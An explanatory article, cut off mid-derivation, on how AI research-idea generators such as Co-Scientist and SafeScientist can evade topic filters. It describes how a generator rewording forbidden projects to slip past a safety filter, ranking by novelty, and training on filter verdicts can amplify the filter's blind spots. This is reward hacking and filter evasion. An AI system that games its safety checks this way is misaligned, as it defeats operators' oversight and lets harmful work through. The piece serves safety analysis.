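# How idea generators learn to evade topic filters

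## What is an idea generator with a topic filter, and how is one built today?

An idea generator is an AI system that proposes large numbers of candidates, such as research hypotheses, molecules or product designs. Most generators of research ideas now run on large language models, programs that learn to write from huge amounts of text. Operators usually want new ideas, so they have the system score each candidate for novelty. They may also want to exclude certain subjects because the work would be dangerous, illegal or against their policy, so they add a topic filter, a classifier or set of rules that checks each candidate and blocks those on a forbidden subject. A generator under pressure to be novel and pass the filter can either leave the forbidden subject or keep proposing the same work in words that the filter misses.

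Suppose a charity funds research on nutrition and refuses to help anyone sell sweetened drinks. It asks a language model for 1,000 project proposals and runs a filter over them. The filter blocks "Making cola more attractive to teenagers" and accepts "Free tap water in school canteens", as the charity wants. But it also accepts "Improving the appeal of flavoured carbonated hydration products among adolescents", which is the cola project in different words, and blocks "Why do some teenagers give up cola?", a study that wouldn't help anyone sell drinks.

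### The restriction and the filter

The topic restriction is the charity's policy as the charity intends it. It covers the work a project would involve, however anyone describes the project. The filter tries to apply this restriction using only the text of the proposal. For each idea x, it computes a score s(x) from that text, say between 0 and 1, and blocks x if the score reaches a threshold t.

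A false acceptance is a forbidden idea that the filter lets through, like the hydration project, and a false rejection is a permitted idea that it blocks, like the study of teenagers who give up cola. Lowering the threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections, and raising it does the opposite.

Say that 100 of the charity's 1,000 proposals break the policy. The filter lets 5 of these through, and it blocks 90 of the 900 permitted ones. The false acceptance rate is then 5 percent and the false rejection rate 10 percent. The charity receives 5 + 810 = 815 accepted proposals, and about 0.6 percent of them are forbidden. That share is the contamination of the accepted set. In general, if p is the fraction of all ideas that are forbidden, a the false acceptance rate and r the false rejection rate, then

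contamination = pa / (pa + (1 − p)(1 − r)).

The 5 percent false acceptance rate depends on both the filter and the ideas it receives. Suppose the filter catches every forbidden proposal that names a soft drink but misses every one that says "hydration products" instead. The second wording is a blind spot, which is a type of forbidden idea or phrasing that the filter regularly accepts. If 5 of the 100 forbidden proposals use that wording, the false acceptance rate is 5 percent. If the generator shifts until 50 of them use it, the same filter has a false acceptance rate of 50 percent, and contamination rises to nearly 6 percent.

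The other number is the novelty score, which measures how different an idea is from those already known or already generated. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, build one that runs from 0 to 1. A language model splits a proposal into its main claims, a search finds similar claims in earlier papers, and the model rates on a five-point scale how fully each earlier claim covers the new one. The novelty score is one minus the weighted average coverage. Other designers simply ask a model for a rating. In the tests of *Mechanist* (2026), a system that proposes hypotheses about the inner workings of AI models, a separate language model scores each hypothesis for novelty. The variety of the whole set is measured with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together. A set is more varied the further its hypotheses lie,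 on average, from their common centre.

Many generators also keep an archive of earlier ideas and compare new ones against it. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, The AI Scientist, which takes machine-learning research from idea to finished paper. It grows an archive of research directions, searches a database of scientific papers, and discards any idea too close to the existing literature. Liu and colleagues found that the novelty checks that reject the most stale work also tend to reject ideas that researchers later carried out.

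Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once someone optimizes it. A low filter score is decent evidence that a proposal respects the charity's policy, as long as proposals haven't been selected for low scores. Once they have, the low scorers include both proposals that really are about tap water and proposals that break the policy in ways the filter misses, and the score can't distinguish between them. How far the measure diverges from its target depends on the optimization pressure, which is how strongly selection or training favours outputs that do well on the measure over the generator's ordinary ones. Picking the best of three proposals exerts little pressure, while breeding new proposals from the winners for a hundred rounds exerts a lot. The law has exceptions. If the generator can change a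 proposal's subject more easily than its wording, pressure from the filter may produce the intended compliance.

### How Co-Scientist produces its ideas

Google's Co-Scientist is a well-documented generator of research hypotheses. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes its design and its tests, which were mostly in biomedicine. Nature published the paper on 19 May 2026, according to Nature Asia (2026). Co-Scientist is now also a product, and Google Cloud's *Accelerate research and development with Co-Scientist agent* lists finding new uses for approved drugs and finding new drug targets among its applications.

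A scientist types a research goal in ordinary language, along with any constraints. The system turns this into a plan with criteria for a good hypothesis. By default, these are alignment with the goal, plausibility, novelty, testability and safety. A supervisor program then assigns tasks to several agents, each a Gemini language model with its own instructions.

The Generation agent writes the first hypotheses. It may search the web for papers and build on them, or simulate a debate among experts and write down the resulting hypothesis. The Reflection agent then reviews each hypothesis as a journal referee would. A quick review without web search discards ideas that are flawed, unoriginal or otherwise unsuitable. The rest get a fuller review with a literature search, and a further check breaks a hypothesis into its assumptions and examines them one by one. On a set of already published ideas,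 the literature search lowered the agent's average novelty rating from 6.14 out of 10 to 2.38.

The Ranking agent then runs a tournament in which it compares hypotheses in pairs and gives each an Elo rating, as used in chess. A new hypothesis starts at 1200. Its rating rises with a win and falls with a defeat, and an upset changes it more than an expected result does. The agent compares top-ranked hypotheses through simulated debates of several turns, which focus on novelty, correctness and testability. Lower-ranked hypotheses get a single quick comparison.

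The Evolution agent writes new hypotheses based on the top-ranked ones. It may combine the best parts of several, simplify one to make it easier to test, repair a weak step using the literature, or use them as inspiration for something quite different. The originals stay in the pool, and each new hypothesis goes back to the Reflection agent and then has to win its own matches. A Meta-review agent summarizes the criticisms that recur in reviews and debates, and the system appends this summary to the other agents' instructions for the next round. The system carries forward what it learns during a run as text, without changing any model's parameters.

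Across 203 research goals, the ratings of Co-Scientist's best hypotheses rose as the runs went on. By Goodhart's law, the ratings could rise without the hypotheses getting better, since they come from language models and, as Gottweis and colleagues note, are "not based on independent ground truth". The team also tested the ratings on GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions with an answer key. Answers with higher ratings were right more often, and the top-rated answer was right 78.4 percent of the time. On 11 open research goals, experts gave Co-Scientist's output the best mean rank among four systems, though at 2.36 it was only slightly better than the 2.5 expected by chance. The ratings therefore carry some information over the range the team examined. It is harder to know how much they would carry on questions without an answer key, after many more rounds of generating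 new hypotheses from the winners.

Other groups have adopted the same pattern. In *CytoCoScientist* (2026), a system for biological research, a language model judges every pair of eligible hypotheses in a tournament. The system then chooses parents for the next round by weighing each hypothesis's rating against how often it has already been a parent.

### Where Co-Scientist checks for safety

Before generating any ideas, the system automatically reviews the scientist's research goal and rejects it if it looks unsafe. A harmless goal can still lead to a harmful idea, so the system also reviews each hypothesis. If one looks unsafe, the system keeps it out of the tournament, stops developing it and does not show it to the user. The Meta-review agent then reviews the research directions as a whole and alerts the user if one seems to be leading to something unsafe. The system also relies on the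 Gemini models' own safeguards, full logs of each run, and the scientist who reads the results. In the team's leukaemia study, the final human review took about three hours.

The check on each hypothesis is the topic filter, in the terms used above. The pseudocode published with the paper does not show how this filter works, because it contains no safety step. Its review function assesses novelty and correctness, then sends every hypothesis to the tournament. The Meta-review agent turns all the reviews into advice for the whole system. If those reviews include safety objections, the generator receives information about what the filter objects to, and can use it to change either the project or just the description. The pseudocode does not show whether this happens.

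Gottweis and colleagues tested the system's review of research goals. They used language models to help assemble 1,200 adversarial goals (dangerous or unethical requests of varying complexity) across 40 biomedical and scientific topics. They added slightly more than 2,000 safe goals to see whether the filter would also block legitimate research. The system passed all checks. If that means it rejected all 1,200 adversarial goals, the false acceptance rate would be below about 0.25 percent with 95 percent confidence, provided that future bad goals resemble the test goals and that the test goals were independent of one another. Neither condition is safe to assume for goals that language models wrote in batches by topic, and the team calls the analysis preliminary.

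The test used goals written in advance. It did not let the system revise a blocked goal over many rounds, as could happen in a generator with a filter inside its loop, and count how many of the revisions got through. It also did not cover hypotheses, which the Evolution agent rewrites. Gottweis and colleagues write that developers must test each component separately, including the safety of intermediate and final hypotheses.

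### SafeScientist and its benchmark

*SafeScientist* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system built around safety checks, which in Co-Scientist are one part of a larger design. The system takes a user's request, has a group of agents discuss it until they settle on an idea, uses scientific tools to gather and analyse information, and writes a paper. Each stage has its own monitor.

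The Prompt Monitor checks the request using LLaMA-Guard, a language model specialized in detecting risky content, and SafeChecker. SafeChecker assesses 17 categories of risk and returns "pass", "warning" or "reject". A warning means that the research is risky but still worth exploring. A rejection by either component stops the request. During the discussion, an Agent Collaboration Monitor checks what the agents write and corrects safety and ethics problems. A Tool-Use Monitor checks for unsafe use of the simulated laboratory equipment. Finally, a Paper Ethic Reviewer compares the draft paper with the ethical standards of major AI conferences before the system releases it.

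To test the design, Zhu and colleagues wrote SciSafetyBench, a benchmark with 240 risky research tasks and a separate set of 120 tasks on the safe use of 30 laboratory tools. The research tasks cover physics, chemistry, biology, materials science, information science and medicine, with ten tasks in each field for each of four sources of risk. In some tasks the user openly asks for something malicious. In others the user disguises a harmful request with academic, fictional or problem-solving language. The remaining tasks involve no bad intent, but either the result may do harm by accident or the procedure itself is hazardous. The disguised requests come closest to the charity's hydration project, since their wording doesn't match their purpose. But here too, people and language models wrote the requests in advance, and no generator adapted the wording to the filter.

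On 20 of the biology tasks, the full system rejected 18 and had an average safety score of 4.83 out of 5. Without the Prompt Monitor, it rejected none and averaged 3.30. Zhu and colleagues gave every rejected task a safety score of 5, so the two remaining papers must have averaged about 3.3, the same as without the monitor. On this evidence, the monitor raised the average only by rejecting tasks. All 20 tasks were risky by design, so the comparison doesn't measure how often the monitor rejects safe ones.

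After the Paper Ethic Reviewer acted on drafts from all six fields, the revised papers scored 44.4 percent higher on ethics than the originals. The score is based on the paper's text, so it can rise because the research has become more responsible or because the language model that wrote the paper has described it more responsibly. Zhu and colleagues also modelled their safety-scoring instructions on the reviewer's design, so the two may well share blind spots. *SciTrace* (2026) builds on the same pipeline and benchmark and carries signs of risk from one stage to the next.

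### Three ways a filter can act on a generator

A filter can affect a generator in three ways, which differ in how much the filter's verdicts influence what the generator writes later.

The simplest design filters only at the end. The generator finishes its work, and then the filter removes some of the results. Blocking an idea doesn't change any later ideas, so the accepted ideas are the generator's ordinary output minus the blocked ones, and the contamination formula above applies directly.

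With selection between rounds, only ideas that pass the filter become parents of the next generation. A proposal about "hydration products" that passes the first round can lead to a dozen variants with the same phrasing in the second. The generator's parameters don't change, but the mix of ideas changes from round to round, and the false acceptance rate can change with it. The effect is stronger if the generator also receives the reasons for each rejection.

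A designer can also use the filter's decisions to train the generator. The reward for an idea might equal its novelty score if the filter accepts it and zero if the filter blocks it. A learning algorithm then adjusts the generator's parameters to make high-reward ideas more likely. The generator may learn to avoid the subject or to rephrase it, and either habit persists after the training run and carries over to new requests.

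Co-Scientist uses selection between rounds. Its review removes unsafe hypotheses before the tournament, and evolved hypotheses go through review again. Gottweis and colleagues state that its feedback works without fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, the usual ways of changing a model's parameters, but they name reinforcement learning from human and experimental feedback as a possible next step. SafeScientist blocks requests at the start, corrects the agents during their discussion and reviews the paper at the end. It uses off-the-shelf language models and leaves joint optimization of its parts to future work. The main text on The AI Scientist describes a novelty filter for ideas but no filter for forbidden topics.

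None of these accounts describes a generator trained on the verdicts of its own topic filter. However, Zhu and colleagues point out that developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback to make language models safer, so the model underlying an idea generator has usually already been trained against some judgement of what is acceptable.

The loops are also extending to the laboratory. In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) connected Co-Scientist to a semi-automated reactor that makes thin layers of material, so that a hypothesis could lead to a physical product. With this kind of setup, an idea that the filter wrongly accepts can become an experiment. Nature Asia reports that the developers of Co-Scientist and of Robin, another research system published in Nature on the same day, stress that a scientist will always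 be in the loop. However, that scientist mostly reads the top-ranked ideas.

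## Why would picking the most novel accepted ideas pick out the filter's mistakes?

Picking the most novel accepted idea can be more likely to select a forbidden one than picking at random. The charity's filter accepted 815 proposals, 5 of them forbidden, so a random pick would break the policy about 0.6 percent of the time. If the charity instead funds the proposal with the highest novelty score, the risk stays at 0.6 percent only if the 5 forbidden proposals score no differently from the other 810. If they tend to score higher, the risk rises, even though the generator has learned nothing and the filter is as good as before.

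### Contamination and amplification

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) analyse this kind of selection mathematically in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*. They consider a language model answering a prompt, but the mathematics applies to any source of candidates with a filter and a score. The procedure draws N candidates independently, discards those the filter rejects, and returns the highest-scoring candidate left, or nothing if the filter rejects all N. They call it "safety hacking" when the returned candidate passes the filter but breaks the rule the filter is meant to enforce. For an idea generator, the score is novelty and the rule is the topic restriction.

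The filter mistakenly accepts some forbidden candidates, and ranking the accepted set by novelty may then pick them more often than their share of the set would suggest. This overrepresentation is called amplification. It depends on how the forbidden candidates score for novelty, so the filter's error rates don't determine it.

To make this exact, choose any novelty level h. Let F(h) be the probability that a single candidate is forbidden, passes the filter and scores above h. Let G(h) be the same probability for a permitted candidate. A forbidden candidate is sure to win if at least one forbidden candidate passes and scores above h while no permitted one does. The chance of a forbidden pick is therefore at least

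(1 − G(h))^N − (1 − G(h) − F(h))^N.

The first term is the chance that no accepted permitted candidate scores above h, and the second term takes away the cases in which no forbidden one does either. Swapping the roles gives a limit from the other side. A permitted candidate is sure to win if at least one passes and scores above h while no forbidden one does, so the chance of a forbidden pick is at most

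1 − (1 − F(h))^N + (1 − F(h) − G(h))^N.

These are the bounds in Theorem 4.1 of Wachi and colleagues. They hold at every level h, so one can choose the h that makes each bound tightest.

Suppose that 1 percent of all candidates are forbidden, pass the filter, and score higher than any permitted candidate that passes. With h set at the highest permitted score, G(h) is 0 and F(h) is 0.01, so the lower bound is 1 − 0.99^N. With the same generator and filter, this bound rises from 0.01 for one draw to about 0.63 for 100 draws and about 0.99 for 500.

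This can happen even if forbidden ideas don't beat every permitted idea. Among the candidates that pass the filter, N × F(h) is the expected number of forbidden ones above level h, and N × G(h) is the expected number of permitted ones. The chance of a forbidden pick approaches 1 as N grows if h can be raised along with N so that the expected number of permitted candidates above it shrinks to zero while the expected number of forbidden ones grows without limit (Theorem 4.2). A related result covers finite N. If the expected number of candidates above some level is at most 0.1 for permitted ones and at least 3 for forbidden ones, the chance of a forbidden pick is at least 0.9 × (1 − e^−3), or about 86 percent.

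Corollary 4.3 shows that a filter and a score can have very small average errors and still lead to forbidden picks. In its example, a generator has only two possible outputs, a permitted one and a forbidden one that appears with a small probability ε. The filter barely accepts the forbidden output, and the score rates it slightly too high. Because both tools are wrong only about this rare output, their root-mean-square errors shrink in proportion to the square root of ε. Yet the forbidden output is picked whenever it appears among the N draws, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^N. If ε is one in a thousand, 3,000 draws give a forbidden pick 95 percent of the time. If ε is ten times smaller, about ten times as many draws give the same probability.

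In that construction the score is wrong, because it ranks one of two equally good outputs above the other. But a forbidden idea can really be new, and then even a perfect novelty score will rank it first. The theorems still apply, because they depend only on the score used for ranking.

The analysis covers independent draws that each go through the filter once, so it doesn't apply to Co-Scientist's evolved hypotheses, which build on earlier winners. Wachi and colleagues think such adaptive searches may amplify a filter's errors more strongly, but they don't prove it. They also extend their result from one prompt to many. If the condition of Theorem 4.2 holds for one research goal in five, the chance of a forbidden pick, averaged over all goals, eventually reaches at least one in five as N grows.

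### How much the upper tails matter

As a hypothetical example, suppose that 2 percent of a generator's ideas are forbidden, and that the filter catches 95 percent of these and wrongly blocks 2 percent of the permitted ones. Then 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1 percent of all ideas are forbidden but accepted, and 0.98 × 0.98 = 96 percent are permitted and accepted. Contamination, the forbidden share of accepted ideas, is therefore about 0.1 percent.

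Now suppose novelty scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for permitted ideas and 1 for forbidden ones, whether or not they pass the filter. With this moderate difference, a random forbidden idea is more novel than a random permitted one about three times in four. But the imbalance grows at higher scores. About 2.3 percent of forbidden ideas score above 3, against 0.13 percent of permitted ideas, a ratio of about 17. Among accepted ideas, the forbidden share therefore rises from 0.1 percent overall to about 1.7 percent above a score of 3, 4.2 percent above 4 and 10 percent above 5.

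The table compares this case with three others. In every case, the scores of permitted ideas have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and only the scores of forbidden ideas change. Each entry is the share of accepted ideas that are forbidden.

| Novelty score | Same scores as permitted ideas | Mean 1 higher | Mean 1 lower | Same mean, twice the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
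| Above 3 | 0.10% | 1.7% | 0.0024% | 4.9% |
| Above 4 | 0.10% | 4.2% | 0.0009% | 43% |
| Above 5 | 0.10% | 10% | 0.0004% | 96% |

If forbidden and permitted ideas have the same distribution of novelty scores, picking the most novel ideas doesn't change the share that is forbidden, however few are picked. If forbidden ideas tend to score lower, picking the most novel ideas removes most of the forbidden ones that the topic filter missed.

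The last column shows the largest growth, even though the average forbidden idea there is no more novel than the average permitted one. Forbidden ideas vary more, so more of them are extremely dull and more are extremely novel, and selection takes only from the novel end. Wachi and colleagues prove a similar result for scoring errors. If the errors have roughly normal upper tails and spread more widely for forbidden candidates than for permitted ones, and the true quality of accepted candidates stays within a finite range, then the probability of a forbidden pick approaches 1 as the number of candidates grows.

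However, it may take a very large number of candidates to get close to this limit. If the mean score of forbidden ideas is 1 higher, the best of 1,000 candidates is forbidden about 1.7 percent of the time, and the best of a million about 8 percent. (Theorem 4.1 gives fairly loose bounds for the best of 1,000 here, from 0.7 to 6.4 percent.) A forbidden idea becomes as likely as a permitted one only at a score of about 7.4, which fewer than one permitted idea in ten trillion reaches. Theorem 4.2 applies, so the probability does approach 1, but only with more ideas than anyone will ever draw. If the scores of forbidden ideas have twice the standard deviation, the best of 1,000 is forbidden about 5 percent of the time, and the best of a million at least 93 percent of the time.

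The risk depends on how forbidden and allowed ideas compare at the very top of the scores, so knowing that forbidden ideas score somewhat higher on average isn't enough. Using a different score can reverse that comparison, as happened when Wachi and colleagues swapped one reward model for another in their language-model experiments.

### Do forbidden ideas score as more novel?

Picking the most novel accepted ideas is likely to pick out the filter's mistakes on some subjects, because a novelty score that compares a proposal with published papers will be high where few papers exist. If journals, funders or the law discourage work on a subject, there are likely to be few papers on it, so a proposal about it will score as novel. But many researchers have studied how advertising affects what teenagers drink, so the charity's cola project would probably get a low novelty score.

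The filter removes the forbidden ideas it recognizes, so the ones it accepts are not typical. A filter that has learned from examples will probably do worst on ideas unlike those examples. If the examples resemble the known literature, the forbidden ideas it misses will also tend to get high novelty scores. The accepted forbidden ideas would then include a larger share with very high novelty scores than forbidden ideas in general.

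The generator's own archive provides a more systematic reason, which is easiest to see in novelty search. This method comes from evolutionary computation, where a program breeds successive generations of candidate solutions. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) describes a version that ignores the goal and rewards only behaviour that differs from what came before. In one test, a simulated robot had to get through a maze with dead ends close to the exit. Rewarding robots for finishing somewhere new produced successful ones after significantly fewer trials than rewarding them for getting near the exit, which led the search into the dead ends.

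Novelty search scores a candidate x by its average distance to its k nearest neighbours:

novelty(x) = (1/k) × [d(x, x₁) + d(x, x₂) + … + d(x, x_k)].

Here x₁ to x_k are the closest candidates in the current generation and a permanent archive, and d is a measure of difference that suits the problem. A candidate that scores above a set threshold joins the archive. As the archive fills in one area, later candidates in that area score lower, so the search spreads out. The method is still used with little change. *Novelty-Based Generation of Continuous Landscapes with Diverse Local Optima Networks* (2026) uses it, with an archive and a threshold, to create varied optimization landscapes.

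### Novelty search under a constraint

Unrestricted novelty search also rewards useless novelty. In a maze without outer walls, a robot can always do something new by wandering further away. Lehman and Stanley therefore introduced minimal criteria novelty search in 2010, which gives a novelty score of zero to any candidate that fails a basic requirement, so that it leaves few or no descendants. A topic filter that blocks an idea before ideas are ranked by novelty has the same effect.

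*Constrained Novelty Search* (Liapis, Yannakakis and Togelius, 2015) found that the minimal-criteria method, which gives every invalid candidate a score of zero, can be too harsh. The study generated maps for strategy games, in which every player's base had to have an open path to every other base and to all resources. A program can check this requirement exactly, but only 10 of a million random large maps met it. In 50 runs that bred new maps by combining two parents, the minimal-criteria method found a valid large map in only 7. Until the first valid map appeared, every candidate scored zero, so the search was random.

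Their alternative keeps two populations. Valid maps compete on novelty, using an archive that contains only valid maps. Invalid maps are kept in a separate population, where the program selects those closest to being valid. When parents in one population produce a child that belongs in the other, the child moves there. This version found a valid large map in all 50 runs. In another version, the invalid maps also compete on novelty, with their own archive. That version found a valid large map in only 30 runs, but on medium maps its valid maps were the most varied of any method. When the program only mutated single parents, every method found valid maps in every run, and the differences in variety were much smaller.

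For game maps, an archive that holds only valid maps does no harm, because the validity check is exact and keeps every invalid map out of the valid population, however novel it would look there. An imperfect topic filter lets some forbidden ideas into the accepted population, where they look novel because the archive contains few or no ideas like them.

The two-population method has another drawback when applied to topics. Liapis and colleagues could count how many paths were missing from an invalid map. For a forbidden topic, the obvious substitute is the filter's own score. If a program keeps selecting the blocked ideas with the lowest scores, it will produce some ideas that have changed subject and some that are still on the forbidden topic but that the filter doesn't detect. Both kinds will move into the accepted population.

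### An archive that forgets what the filter blocked

In a simplified example, every possible idea is a point on a line from 0 to 10, and the distance between two points is how different the two ideas are. Ideas between 8 and 10 are forbidden. The generator has run for a long time, so its archive contains ideas at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 8. It has also proposed many ideas between 8 and 10, but the filter blocked them all, so the archive contains none of them.

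If an idea's novelty score is its average distance from its ten nearest neighbours in the archive, a new permitted idea halfway between two stored ones, away from the ends of the line, scores 0.25. A forbidden idea at 9, whose nearest neighbours lie between 7.1 and 8, scores 1.45, and one at 10 scores 2.45. The first forbidden idea that the filter misses will therefore score about six to ten times as high as a typical permitted idea, even if the generator has proposed almost the same thing a hundred times before. If the archive had stored the blocked ideas at the same spacing, a forbidden idea at 9.05 would score 0.25, the same as the permitted idea.

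The advantage wears off as mistakes accumulate. Once the archive contains a forbidden idea at 9, other ideas close to 9 score lower. If the generator carries on until the forbidden stretch is as full as the rest, the archive will contain 20 forbidden ideas and 81 permitted ones, so about a fifth of it will be forbidden. A filter that blocks 95 percent of attempts all along the stretch only delays this outcome, because each gap takes about 20 attempts to fill. A filter that always misses ideas between 9 and 9.2 but catches every other forbidden idea would admit only about three. After a long search for novelty, the forbidden share therefore depends more on how much of the forbidden stretch the filter ever lets through than on how often it fails.

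Gaps in the papers a novelty check can search do affect its results, even though real ideas don't lie on a line. Liu and colleagues reworded 95 published papers into 380 proposals and gave each novelty check a small pool of earlier papers for comparison. The check from CoI-Agent, a system that generates research ideas, rejected 368 of the 380 when the pool included the original paper, but only 31 without it. Most of the same proposals became "new" because one paper was missing. The researchers removed published papers, not ideas that a topic filter had blocked, but the situation is much the same for the novelty check.

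The result also suggests that a better novelty check makes the archive effect stronger. A retrieval-based check by Si and colleagues rejected all 380 proposals with the original in the pool and 359 without it. Removing the original made little difference because the check rejected almost everything. A better check, which compares an idea with its closest predecessors, is more likely to mistake an old idea for a new one when those predecessors are missing.

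*Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (Lingo and Chhajer, 2026) presents a language-model generator with this kind of memory. It produces ideas in batches of five on topics such as sustainable packaging. The model estimates how obvious each idea is, and the system discards the obvious ones. The system then uses embeddings to compare the rest with all previously accepted ideas, discards any that are too similar to a stored one, and adds the others to the memory. With plain repeated prompting, an average of 5.6 percent of late ideas were near-copies of early ones. With the full system, none were.

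Before each batch, the system gives the model a list of which categories have many accepted ideas and which have few. In every fourth batch, it concentrates on the categories with the fewest, and a sample instruction requires at least half of the new ideas to belong to them. The system has no topic filter, but if an operator placed one before the memory, a category whose ideas the filter had always blocked would not appear on the list, because the list only counts accepted ideas. After a single false acceptance, the category would appear with a count of one, and the system would treat it as a gap and ask the model for more.

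In *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search*, Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2022) show with small examples that an archive can help a search return to places it has already visited, instead of always pushing it steadily away from them. They argue that the archive's main benefit is to correct biases in exploration, such as those caused by a poor distance measure. An archive that systematically leaves out one region could introduce its own bias. How strongly that bias draws the search towards the missing region will depend on the distance measure and on how new candidates arise.

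### Why the effect may be weak

The archive effect requires an archive of the generator's own ideas. Many research systems instead look for similar work in the published literature, as Liu and colleagues describe in their survey of 17 systems. A topic filter can't remove work from the literature, so blocked ideas look no newer than they otherwise would. Even a system with an archive may compare new ideas with the whole current generation before it discards the blocked ones. The blocked ideas then make similar ideas look less novel for one round.

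An empty region also doesn't make the generator produce ideas that fall in it. Lehman and Stanley point out that a search can't be aimed at sparse areas, because nobody knows in advance which changes lead there. It can only reward candidates that happen to land in them. In the simplest design, where the filter acts once at the end, the generator keeps producing forbidden ideas at the same rate, no matter how novel they would look. This limit protects the filter less when the generator is a language model, which can act on a description of the gap, as Lingo and Chhajer's system shows.

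Many novelty checks only accept or reject, so extra novelty brings no advantage once an idea passes. In the example with the mean 1 higher, a check that passed the more novel half of the accepted ideas would raise the forbidden share from 0.10 percent to about 0.18 percent. One that passed only the top 4 percent would raise it to about 0.6 percent, so nearly all the ideas that passed would still be permitted.

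Ratings on a short scale set a similar limit. Suppose a judge rates novelty from 1 to 5 and gives a 5 to 10 percent of accepted permitted ideas and 30 percent of accepted forbidden ones. If the operator picks at random among the ideas rated 5, the forbidden share is about three times the contamination, or 0.3 percent. No mark is higher than 5, so the condition of Theorem 4.2 fails and drawing more ideas won't raise the share further.

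Novelty is seldom the only criterion. Co-Scientist, for example, also ranks ideas on correctness and testability in its tournament debates. If forbidden and permitted ideas do equally well on those criteria, the ranking depends less on novelty, which weakens whatever advantage forbidden ideas have. If forbidden ideas do worse, they may even make up a smaller share of the top-ranked ideas than of all accepted ideas.

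Errors in the novelty score can also weaken this effect, and current scores contain many. Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, tested six language models as judges of novelty, using ideas from a language model and conference papers whose reviewers had agreed about their originality. When told in the prompt that reviewers had found one of two ideas novel and the other not, some judges changed their verdict on more than half of the pairs, and accuracy shifted by over 50 percentage points in some cases. Giving the judges related papers or more time to reason helped little.

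In the worked example, suppose the judge adds random errors as large as the real variation in novelty, and the operator keeps ideas more than three standard deviations above the permitted average. The forbidden share of the kept ideas falls from 1.7 percent to about 0.8 percent. With errors three times as large, it falls to about 0.3 percent, but the ranking is then nearly random, so it is bad at finding good ideas and amplifies the filter's mistakes only a little.

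This reassurance depends on the errors being equally large for both groups. If the judge is more erratic about forbidden ideas, the scores of those ideas spread more widely and the example moves towards the last column of the table, where amplification is strongest. Unequal errors are plausible, since Sternlicht and colleagues found that judges comparing pairs of ideas became much more sensitive to the prompt when one idea came from a language model. But they tested ideas from ordinary AI research, so it is still unknown whether judges are more erratic about forbidden topics than permitted ones.

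## What changes when the generator is trained on the filter's verdicts?

Training the generator on the filter's verdicts changes what it writes, not just which ideas the operator keeps. If the charity does this, its generator may start writing about tap water, so that fewer than 100 of the next 1,000 proposals are forbidden. It may instead start writing about hydration products, so that more than 5 forbidden proposals get past the filter.

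The economist Joshua Gans, in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), describes training as a way to save work because it builds the choice among many candidates into the generator, so the operator no longer has to draw and compare them each time. Training also builds in the errors in that choice. If the charity later repairs its filter, selection among candidates improves at once, but a generator trained on the old filter keeps the habits it learned.

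In reinforcement learning, the generator writes a batch of ideas, and the learning algorithm makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. The updated generator writes the next batch, so a phrasing that passes the filter appears more often and is reinforced again.

### What each kind of feedback reveals

A yes-or-no verdict gives the generator the least information. Every blocked proposal gets zero reward, so the rewards don't show which one came closest to passing. The generator can find a blind spot in the filter only by happening to write an idea that falls in it. If one idea in 1,000 is forbidden but accepted, a batch of 100 has about a 10 percent chance of containing one.

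*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats all such signals as lossy compression of what people want. Very different behaviours can receive the same score, as when a checker gives equal marks to a valid proof and a fabricated argument. The tap-water project and the hydration project also score the same, because the filter accepts both.

A generator trained on a graded score can learn which changes bring a blocked plan closer to passing. Suppose a filter blocks any marketing plan that scores 0.5 or above, and a plan scores 0.95 if it says "cola", 0.8 if it says "soft drinks" and 0.6 if it says "carbonated beverages". The filter blocks all three versions, but a generator whose reward is one minus the score gets a higher reward for each milder wording. It would also get a higher reward for each step towards another subject. Since the reward keeps rising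 as the score falls below 0.5, the generator may abandon permitted subjects that resemble forbidden ones, such as the study of teenagers who give up cola.

With preference pairs, a person or a model reads two ideas and picks the better one. Developers usually assume that idea i beats idea j with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ))), where r is a hidden quality score, and train a reward model to estimate r from many choices. One pair shows only which idea was preferred, but enough pairs yield a graded score, including for ideas that the filter would block. The reward model also adds errors. If the judge is a language model, as Wang and colleagues note, the reward also inherits that model's blind spots and its preferences about language.

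Written reasons can reveal more per rejection than other kinds of verdict. "We don't fund projects that help sell sweetened drinks" explains the topic restriction, while "Blocked for mentioning cola and teenagers" shows which words set off the filter, and the easiest fix is to replace those two words.

Reasons can also steer a generator without any training, as the recurring criticisms in Co-Scientist's instructions do. Even an evolutionary loop without reasons can resemble training. Suppose that in each round an accepted permitted idea leaves one descendant, while an accepted forbidden idea leaves two because it scores as more novel. Suppose also that each descendant is permitted or forbidden like its parent. If the pool starts with 980 permitted ideas for every forbidden one that passes, the two groups are about equal after ten rounds, because the forbidden group has grown by a factor of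 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The operator can restore the original generator by clearing the pool and the instructions, whereas the effects of training are harder to undo.

### The optimum of reward minus a penalty

Developers often penalize a generator for departing from its original behaviour, so that it doesn't wander into text that the reward misjudges. Let π₀(x) be the probability that the original generator writes idea x, and π(x) the probability after training. The usual measure of the change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

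D = Σ π(x) log(π(x)/π₀(x)),

where the sum runs over all ideas. It is zero if nothing has changed, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. If r(x) is the reward, training tries to maximize

Σ π(x) r(x) − βD,

where β sets the strength of the penalty.

To find the optimum, define a new distribution

π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

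β log Z − β Σ π(x) log(π(x)/π*(x)).

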